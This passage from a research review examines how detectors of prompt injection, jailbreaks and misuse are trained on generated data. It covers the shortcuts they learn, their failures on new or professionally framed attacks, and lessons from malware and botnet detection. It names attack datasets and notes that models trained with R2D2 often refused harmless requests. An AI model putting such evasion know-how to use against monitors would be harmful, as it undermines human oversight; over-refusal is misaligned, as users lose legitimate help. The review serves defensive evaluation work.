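The finding complicates the claim about safety-tuned generators. Here the safety-tuned model wrote good harmless examples, and models without safety training wrote the attacks, as critics of such generators would recommend. The shortcut arose because each kind of model wrote only one side of the data. Any consistent difference between the two generators' writing, such as length, formatting or tone, could cause the same problem. A developer can reduce the risk by having every generator write both harmful and harmless examples. The hedged, half-refusing answers that a filter would normally discard could also be valuable if someone labels them by their content.

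### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The tests described so far check for particular shortcuts. Leaving a whole dataset out of training can reveal a problem even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Fomin used this method to measure the fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. One very small dataset among the 18 shares its system prompt with another, so Fomin merged the two and left out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

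The drop was similar for Gemma 3 27B, at 8.0 percentage points, but about twice as large for two small Qwen models, at 15.4 and 16.5 points. The average also combines very different results from individual datasets. The table gives recall for the Llama probe on six attack-only datasets, each left out of training in turn.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in tools' replies | 98.9% |
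| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful tasks, some with a background text | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench contain the same category of attack, but recall on them differs by 48 points. A quarter of the HarmBench tasks in this test ask for copyrighted text, which a probe trained on other attacks probably classifies as harmless. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, recall on the pair fell from 71% to 45%. Training on one dataset therefore seems to help a detector catch attacks from the other, which would make sense if half of these HarmBench tasks were modelled on AdvBench and similar sets. This makes HarmBench a less than fully independent test for a detector trained on AdvBench.

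The results also depend on which model the probe reads. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected almost all of the InjecAgent attacks, while one on the smallest Qwen model detected none. Both had an AUC above 0.99 in same-source tests, so those tests did not reveal the difference.

Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts do not fully explain the drop. Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets with a real mixture of both, and accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset.

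### Finding the shortcuts

To see what the probes were using, Fomin used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as email formatting. A classifier given these features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% using the raw activations that produced the AUC figures above. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

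The ability to recognise a dataset is not a flaw in itself. Company emails and attempts to extract a password differ in content, and a good representation of text should reflect that. It becomes a problem if the detector uses those differences to decide what is an attack. Fomin's retention measure looks for this. A linear probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious". Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn and compared the new weight with the original:

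rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the feature's weight when dataset i is missing. The minimum picks out the dataset whose removal hurts the feature most.

In an invented example with three datasets, a feature has a weight of 0.80 when the probe trains on all of them. Its weight is 0.76 without the first dataset (a ratio of 0.95), 0.72 without the second (0.90) and 0.16 without the third (0.20). The feature's retention is the lowest ratio, 0.20, so most of its weight depended on the third dataset. If removing the third dataset had changed the weight to −0.08 instead, retention would be −0.10, and the feature would count as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

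Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 were shortcuts. Eight of them were about as active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple check might have caught them. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack until the right dataset was left out. One kept only 3% of its weight. In Gemma, 22 of the 50 features were shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share for Llama ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

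The measure can also mislabel a useful feature as a shortcut. Mosscap and the small set merged into it supply the benchmark's only password-extraction attacks. A feature that responds to these attacks will probably lose most of its weight when Mosscap is removed, because no examples of them remain. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, and some may be legitimate. Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on a single dataset, but someone still has to inspect the feature to decide whether it is related to harm.

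Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of safety tuning. GPT-4 wrote the prompts in WildJailbreak, an uncensored model wrote AdvBench, researchers wrote HarmBench, and Enron's staff wrote the harmless emails. The datasets also differ in subject, format, age and language. The results show that a detector's performance depends heavily on which datasets it trained on.

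### Remedies that failed and some that might work

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on particular datasets. The table shows how much each one changed overall performance, in percentage points, on datasets left out of training. Fomin tested the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if its internal representation reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
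| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, in a milder form | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The penalty's results varied from run to run, and Fomin doesn't rule out that better settings exist.

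The most informative failure was deleting the 16 directions that identify datasets, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the probe's weight lay along the dataset directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies datasets therefore also seems to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, so a method that removes it will damage detection.

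All seven remedies rearrange or discard what is already in the data. Changing the data itself may be more promising, although the evidence is thin. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe how their company developed a small detector of injections and jailbreaks over several versions. The first version did well on data like its training data but reached an F1 of only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. Standard techniques against overfitting raised F1 by 0.048. Later, when licensing problems forced the team to drop some of its data sources, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.023. The team concludes that varied sources matter more than training technique. But its main tests contained only 50 and 200 examples, a language model wrote the smaller one, and dropping sources also reduced the amount of training data.

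A more targeted approach breaks the link between vocabulary and label. The dataset for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open detector, pairs harmful prompts with harmless "twins" that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but have a legitimate purpose. The source pool contains 155,769 such twins. If a word like "malware" appears equally often on both sides, it no longer predicts the label, and the detector has to use something else.

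The detector could learn another shortcut instead. Each twin gets its legitimate purpose from one of nine fixed angles, including historical, scientific, journalistic and legal ones, so a detector might learn that a question with a scholarly or professional framing is safe. Some real misusers use this framing, such as the Iranian group that posed as students working on a paper. Training data for this method would also need harmful requests with respectable cover stories, so that the framing doesn't predict the label either.

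## When unrealistic attacks still train a good defence: evidence from computer security

A detector trained on artificial attacks may learn some of the wrong cues and still catch real attacks. Computer security researchers have tested this directly because, much like developers of misuse detectors, they must choose between realistic attacks that are slow to make and crude ones that take almost no effort.

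*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic ones, using seven datasets in three domains. The attacks are adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify them. The usual defence is adversarial hardening, in which the developer creates such examples, labels them correctly and trains the model on them.

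### Cheap attacks in three domains

In the text domain, the models classified film reviews, tweets and news articles. Only the tweets, which were labelled offensive or not, relate to harm. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, takes little compute. It changes letters in influential words, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, so TextFooler might change the same phrase to "faintly executed comedy".

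The second domain is botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a detector identifies from measurements of their traffic. The simpler attack, PGD, takes little compute and changes the measurements in whatever direction makes the detector most likely to err. The resulting measurements can be impossible, such as a total byte count that doesn't equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The researchers listed such rules, and none of PGD's examples satisfied the full list. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related measurements together, so that all of its examples satisfied the rules.

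In the third domain, the detector looks for Windows malware using 24,222 features of each program. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program itself and runs it in a sealed environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks alter only the list of features. They are PGD and two versions of MoEvA2, one with rules about which combinations of features are possible and one without.

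A realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to make as one from the fastest attack in the same domain. PWWS took 0.57 seconds per example, compared with 0.15 for DeepWordBug, and AIMED took 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 for PGD.

The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly. For text, the models in the last column trained on TextFooler's examples. For botnets and malware, they trained on the same attack used in the test.

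| Dataset | Attack in the test | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
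| Botnet (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the PWWS rows are the fairest comparison, because none of the models had trained on PWWS. There, training on DeepWordBug produced between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did. In the other rows it produced only 12% to 31%, but those rows favoured TextFooler because the test attacks came from the same source as its training attacks. Even the best hardened model misclassified more than half of the altered texts.

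It is also debatable how realistic the "realistic" text attacks are. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged film and service reviews altered by nine attacks. They thought a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 65.5% of PWWS's, compared with 21.4% of the originals. TextFooler's success in training models to resist PWWS may therefore have little to do with realism. Both attacks swap synonyms, so training on one helps a model resist the other.

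The botnet result is the clearest success for unrealistic data. The original Neris detector missed every FENCE attack, and training on impossible traffic made it catch them all. PGD also did less damage to ordinary performance. On Virut, AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 after hardening with PGD and to 0.719 after hardening with FENCE. But the Rbot detector was poor to begin with, with an AUC of 0.635, and the researchers' table has no false positive rates. The hardened detectors may have reached 100% partly by flagging more traffic of every kind. (The paper's prose gives slightly lower figures than its table, including 99.7% for the best result.)

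For malware, training on unrealistic attacks did not help. MoEvA2's failure is the most interesting because its examples obeyed every rule the researchers had written down and took 36 seconds each to make, nearly as long as AIMED's. The detector trained on them still did half a point worse than the original. A developer who filters generated prompts for plausibility could have the same problem, since prompts can pass every check and still not improve a detector trained on them.

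Two details of the malware experiment may exaggerate the gap. PGD cannot work directly on the type of detector the researchers used, so they ran it against a separate neural network, and its examples exploited that network's weaknesses. AIMED was also the only realistic attack in the test, and it changed the same 266 features every time. A detector trained on its examples could have learned to recognise AIMED's edits, which might not help against another realistic attack. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found that hardening methods still mostly work on features, or ignore the limits on what an attacker can do to a real program.

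### More of the same

Unrealistic examples take little computing time to generate, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that generating about four times as many didn't make up for their lower quality. For text, this brought DeepWordBug's computing time roughly level with TextFooler's, but models trained on DeepWordBug's examples still never reached the accuracy of those trained on TextFooler's. For malware, going from 1,500 examples to 6,000 changed almost nothing.

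They conclude that unrealistic examples which don't help on a small scale never will, however much computing time is spent on them. That claim is stronger than their evidence. Making 6,000 malware examples with PGD takes about 12 seconds, while making 1,500 with AIMED takes almost 19 hours, so the test did not come close to giving the two methods equal computing time. Still, the accuracy curve was flat and gave no sign that a larger batch would have worked. If a language model keeps writing the same few kinds of attack, generating more of them probably won't help either.

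### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the domains differed, the researchers compared the changes that each pair of attacks made to the same original example. They measured direction by the cosine similarity of the two changes, where 0 means that the directions were unrelated. They measured distance by a ratio they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

Here x is the original example, x̂ is the altered one, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest genuine example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. D is the straight-line distance. If the nearest harmless program is 10 units from a piece of malware and the attack moves the malware 5 units, its aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by the distance to a genuine example makes scores comparable across domains that measure different things.

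| Dataset | Cosine similarity between the attacks | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet (Virut) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

(The text rows compare DeepWordBug with TextFooler. The researchers left out the news articles, which have more than two classes.)

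Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they move the input in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. This fits the malware result, where the two kinds of attack differed in both direction and distance, but it doesn't explain why hardening worked better for botnets than for text. The cosine similarities are about the same in those two domains, and the distances match better for text, where hardening only partly worked. On the botnet datasets Neris and Virut, the realistic attack, FENCE, moved examples about four times as far as the unrealistic one, PGD, yet training on PGD's examples gave complete protection.

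The researchers explain the botnet result by noting that both attacks changed the same measurement most, the number of bytes sent from one network port. The detector apparently had one big weakness, which the unrealistic attack found as easily as the realistic one. For text, they found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's and so covered more of the places where the model goes wrong. But their measure of spread is a sum over examples, so it also rises with the number of examples an attack produces.

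The malware row also warrants caution. The published table gives a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED's scores and 629 for MoEvA2's, but MoEvA2's scores are a few thousand positive numbers that average 0.02, so their standard deviation can't be 629. If the two entries were swapped, a few extreme cases may account for AIMED's average of 42. Because there are only three domains and the researchers explained the results after seeing them, the importance of direction and aggressiveness is best treated as a plausible hypothesis, and coverage may matter at least as much.

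### How far this carries over to generated prompts

The general idea applies easily to AI defences. Generated attacks are useful if training on them corrects the mistakes that real attacks would exploit, and a reader can't judge that by how natural the prompts sound. Oddly formal phishing requests might train a good detector if they vary in the ways that real ones do.

The measurements are harder to transfer because both require an original example that two attacks have altered. A language model usually writes an attack from scratch, and most real requests have no earlier version either. The closest natural equivalent is a request that a chatbot refused, followed by the same user's rewording, as in some of the cases that OpenAI and Google describe. The aggressiveness ratio is also unreliable where harmful and harmless messages are nearly identical, because its denominator is then close to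 zero and even a trivial rewording scores as extremely aggressive.

There are also two reasons to expect less from generated prompts than from PGD. First, PGD searches for the detector's own errors, whereas a model asked to write fraud requests has no information about the detector. Second, all the hardened models had real data to start from. The botnet detectors, for example, trained on real botnet traffic and altered copies of it, while a developer with no examples of real misuse may have only generated attacks.

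The closest test with language models concerns refusals rather than detectors. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests while an attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The altered embeddings need not match any real word, so nobody could type such an attack. This training still made five models much more resistant to three kinds of text attack, although the tests used only 40 harmful requests. It also took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attacks made of real text. Despite using real text, R2D2 still learned a shortcut, picking up the grammar of its harmful training data and often refusing harmless requests.

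The size of the changes to the input also seems to matter. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives an upper limit on a simplified model's error under attack. The limit falls as the changes to the embeddings during training get larger.

But this protection has gaps that more realistic data might fill. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardened models still fail on attacks as simple as a translated prompt. Hu and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the embedding method, attribute this to training data that covers too little of what people might write. They had another language model generate varied, likely-sounding prompts, combined these with embedding attacks, and got much better protection than earlier methods had.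 *MixAT* (2025) likewise reports that combining embedding attacks with text attacks works better than using either alone. As in the text results above, training on unnatural attacks gives some protection, and adding attacks that cover more of the possible inputs gives more.

### Detectors that fail outside the laboratory

Security researchers have also long seen detectors do well in tests and badly in use. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that academics had built. Part of their answer was that real traffic is far more varied than laboratory data. A threshold that gives few false alarms in the laboratory may therefore give many on a live network. The same could happen to a developer who sets a misuse detector's threshold using generated attacks and tidy harmless prompts,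 because real users also paste in error logs, song lyrics and half-finished sentences.

A decade later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) showed in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* how a simulated attack can make a detector look better than it is. They examined a 119-minute recording of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, in which researchers had staged an infection by the Mirai botnet. Kitsune, a detector built from many small neural networks, had an AUC of 0.968 on this recording. A rule that only counts packets and raises an alarm when the count is unusual had an AUC of 0.998. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

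The rule is not a good botnet detector. It worked because the staged attack flooded the network, and normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began. A real infection would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic. Generated attacks can also be conspicuous, for example if they are all the same length or all include an explicit criminal purpose. A very simple baseline can reveal this. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that counting words worked almost as well as their probes.

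### Training on data from the future

Malware changes quickly, so the date of the training data matters. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known detectors of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With apps from all three years split at random into training and test sets, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Training on 2014 and testing on the two later years lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. The random split had let the detectors train on close relatives of the test malware, including relatives that appeared later than some of the malware they were tested on.

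A language model can leak information about the test attacks into the training data even when the data is split properly. For example, a developer might generate training attacks with a 2026 model and test the detector on chat logs from 2023 and 2024. Many of the jailbreaks in those logs were circulating online, so the model's training data probably included them. High recall on the logs would then be weak evidence that the detector can catch new jailbreaks. A generator whose training data ends before the test attacks first appeared is safer.

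A related error occurs when the harmful and harmless examples come from different periods. With such a dataset, the two Android detectors scored 0.77 and 0.65, well above their realistic scores. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for a recently introduced function. A detector trained on harmless prompts from an old chat log and attacks from a new model could make the same mistake, for example by treating a mention of a recent product as a sign of malice.

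A high proportion of malware in the test set can hide all of this. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even in the test that respected dates. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95. Generators make it easy to produce test sets that are mostly attacks, and a detector that has learned nothing can get a high F1 score on such a set.

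An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

### Common pitfalls and how often they occur

These mistakes are common even in good research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, which includes training on future data, affected 73%. More than half tested their systems only in the laboratory. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems. Arp and colleagues also wrote to the papers' authors, and 92% of the 49 who replied agreed that laboratory-only tests are frequent in the field.

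One of their case studies closely resembles a typical dataset of generated attacks. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mixture that arises easily from public collections. Two detectors caught 96.4% and 88.3% of the malware, but only 84.6% and 73.4% when the malware also came from Google Play. The web address of Google Play had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detectors had partly learned which store an app came from.

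If a developer takes harmless prompts from real users and attacks from a language model, the detector can learn to recognize who wrote a prompt rather than whether it is an attack. Real misusers are people, so such a detector would classify their requests as harmless. Arp and colleagues list synthetic data among the possible remedies for sampling bias, but they also warn against mixing incompatible sources. Adding generated attacks to a log of real harmless messages applies that remedy but mixes sources in the way they warn against. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can reveal some of the damage if the held-out dataset contains attacks written by people.

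A newer review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), suggests that researchers rarely consider these risks when they train on generated text. It examined 72 security papers about language models from 2023 and 2024. Ten of the papers (13.9%) trained a model on text written by other models, and none of the ten discussed the risk. Of all 72 papers, 65% definitely or probably had leaks between training and test data. In an experiment on finding software flaws, leaking a fifth of the test data into training raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Near-copies like those in AdvBench are a similar kind of leak.

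Evertz and colleagues also found that a language model's labels can depend on its version. They gave the same tweets to three versions of GPT-4 and asked which were hateful. Recall was 82% for the oldest version, 41% for the next and 62% for the newest. The later versions had a higher threshold for labelling a tweet hateful. If a developer uses such a model to decide which generated texts count as attacks, a routine update to the model could produce a very different training set, even with the same generator.

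### When almost every alarm is false

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The share of its alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

The detector raises about 111 false alarms for every attack it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of generated attacks and harmless prompts, 98.9% of its alarms would be correct.

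Better attack data can do little about this directly. If perfectly realistic training attacks raised recall to 100%, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the original recall would raise that share to 8.3%, and raising it to half would require a false positive rate of about 0.009%. Realistic attacks can help lower the false positive rate only indirectly, if training on them helps the detector separate attacks from benign activity well enough for the developer to raise the threshold without losing recall.

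Measuring such a low rate also takes a lot of harmless data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take more than 33,000 harmless messages that resemble what real users send, with no false alarms.

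## How detectors perform on real conversations and unfamiliar prompts

The tests closest to deployment use messages from real users, or prompts that a detector's developer had probably never seen. They measure how much a detector's performance drops when the data change, and several offer clues about the cause, but none compares a safety-tuned generator with a less cautious one.

### The same classifier with different training data

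The oldest of these tests is the 2023 experiment in which Lin and colleagues trained one small language model on different datasets and tested each version on Vicuna users' messages. Their full results include F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are really toxic:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Training data | Who wrote it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
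|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 |
| Jigsaw | People commenting online | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| RealToxicPrompts | People writing web pages | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | People talking to older chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| Six earlier datasets combined | Mostly people | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | People talking to Vicuna | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

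(Two of the six earlier datasets are not listed separately. They did worse, with F1 scores of 18.6 and 0.)

The detector trained on Jigsaw's human comments, which were not written to a chatbot, did no better than the one trained on ToxiGen's machine-written statements. The Jigsaw detector missed four in five toxic messages, and the ToxiGen detector flagged far too many messages. The best of the earlier datasets was ConvAbuse, the one whose writers were also talking to a chatbot, though its F1 varied a good deal between training runs. The setting seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Safety tuning can't explain ToxiGen's low score, because GPT-3, which generated the statements, had not been trained to refuse.

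ToxicChat leads partly because its training and test data come from the same source. ToxiGen's precision may be overstated, because Lin and colleagues computed these scores only on messages that people had labelled, after an automatic tool had set aside those it rated as very unlikely to be toxic. A detector that flags too much would probably have flagged some of those too.

Combining the datasets did not help much. The model trained on all six had a lower F1 than those trained on RealToxicPrompts or ConvAbuse alone. It also caught only 5% of jailbreaks, compared with 80% for the model trained on ToxiGen alone, so adding the other five datasets removed most of ToxiGen's benefit for detecting jailbreaks.

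Newer guard models train on requests to chatbots, so they should do better on ToxicChat. *RealGuard* (2026) reports their F1 scores on harmful requests from ToxicChat and two other collections combined: 68.8 for Llama Guard 3, 65.5 for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 79.9 for Roblox Guard 1.0. These scores are hard to compare with the 72.1 above because they include the other two collections. ToxicChat has also been public since 2023, so some of the newer models may have trained on it.

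A guard can also score badly because its developer defined harm differently from the test. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models and labels each answer separately from its prompt. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Existing guards that had trained on prompts, or on other definitions of harm, had a precision of at most 0.50 on these labels, so at least half of what they flagged was safe. More realistic attacks would not fix this, because the guards were trained to judge something different from what these labels record.

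### A large drop on new prompts

The biggest reported drop on unfamiliar prompts comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that every guard did worse on the new prompts.

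Accuracy is an awkward measure here, because it counts harmless prompts that a guard correctly allows. By the study's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. The totals are detailed enough to work out recall approximately:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public attacks | Recall, new attacks |
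|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. The study's list of sources includes another 100 harmless prompts that do not fit its totals.)

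The three best guards did perform worse on the new set, but Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell mostly because that set had so few harmless prompts for it to allow. It caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets.

The gap in Qwen3Guard's results is far larger than the 8.2-percentage-point margin of error Young gives for the new prompts, so the small sample does not explain it. A more important limitation is that Young wrote the prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The prompts therefore reflect one researcher's idea of a hard test, not how often real misusers write that way.

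Training overlap is another possible cause. The public prompts include jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, which the developers of these guards could easily have used. Young suspects this but says the study can't prove it. The two sets also differ in style, so a guard might do better on the public prompts even if it had not been trained on any of them. Most of the public attacks are explicit, while many of the new ones claim a professional purpose. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 97% on 28 prompts with a corporate framing and 77% on 47 with a research framing.

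Some real misusers use cover stories like these, as the Iranian group did when it posed as students. But several of the prompts that Young labels as attacks are hard to tell from ordinary questions. One is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and the answer is standard safety advice. Another is a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A guard that allows these is arguably right. The 34% therefore reflects disagreements over labels as well as missed attacks.

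In 13.6% of its responses, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it, so a few of the detectors' errors had nothing to do with recognising harm.

The results are consistent with the idea that guards learn to detect overt requests but miss concealed ones. They provide little evidence about generators, because the study did not vary the guards' training data.

### Failures that became public

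Testing detectors on documented incidents avoids relying on conversations that researchers invented. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents involving AI systems and collected 68 harmful conversations with credible evidence of what the chatbot wrote. They also produced a safe version of each by having GPT-4o redraft the chatbot's replies and then editing the drafts by hand. They ran both sets through ten moderation systems and found a significant gap in protection.

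Most of the incidents were not misuse, so this is not direct evidence that detectors fail outside the laboratory. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% to flaws in the model, 9% to technical faults and only 15% to intentional abuse. If those shares apply to the 68 conversations, about ten of them involved abuse. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation. In one, Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video, and the value of its parent company fell by $100 billion. Even a detector trained on perfectly realistic attacks would not be expected to flag that conversation, because it contained no attack.

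Public incident reports also leave out misuse. People share a chatbot's embarrassing answers and journalists write about them, but a fraudster whose emails work has every reason to keep quiet. *RealHarm* is useful to a company worried about its reputation, but it has only a handful of cases for testing attack data.

### A success with data from GPT-4o

The best evidence against the claim comes from probes trained entirely on a safety-tuned model's writing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples for probes that read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The best design had an average AUC of 0.916 on six outside datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data.

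When the researchers asked GPT-4o for examples directly, it relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they split the task into steps. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations in the same field, one with serious consequences and one without. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. Finally, the researchers removed ambiguous examples and those with the most obvious telltale words. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe must have learned more than a list of alarming words.

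The detector still relied partly on surface wording. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that described a crime in ethical-sounding language.

The outside datasets were quite unlike the training data. McKenzie and colleagues measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each word or word piece w appears in the test data (P) and the training data (Q):

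D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / Q(w) )

Identical frequencies give a distance of 0. The synthetic test set was 0.02 from the training data, and the outside datasets were 0.82 to 2.50 from it. A greater distance did not always mean a worse result. Anthropic's red-teaming conversations were further from the training data than the Aya red-teaming set (1.77 against 0.82), but the probe did better on them, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.90. GPT-4o's examples were unrealistic in wording, one of the four meanings of "realistic", but were still useful.

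The result has limited bearing on misuse because McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as one where the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. In one of their examples, a resident asks how to document illegal dumping by a chemical plant. The resident isn't misusing the chatbot, so GPT-4o's safety tuning shouldn't make it refuse to write the message or soften it. Generating this data therefore avoids the main difficulty with attack data, which is getting a cautious model to write as someone with bad intentions.

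Most of the test data also isn't about misuse. Three of the six datasets contain medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. A fourth is synthetic. The two red-teaming sets are closest to misuse, but their labels describe how much is at stake, not whether the user means harm. GPT-4o assigned the labels for both training and testing, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. When they checked a sample by hand, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time overall, but only 75% on Aya.

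However, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe is suitable as a first filter that passes cases on for closer inspection, but not as the only monitor where a false alarm affects the user.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the outside datasets' development sets improved the probes considerably. Even with 256 such examples, a probe first trained on the synthetic data did better than one trained only on the real examples. Here, synthetic data from a safety-tuned model worked well as a supplement to real data rather than a replacement for them.

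### What changed for Gemini's probes

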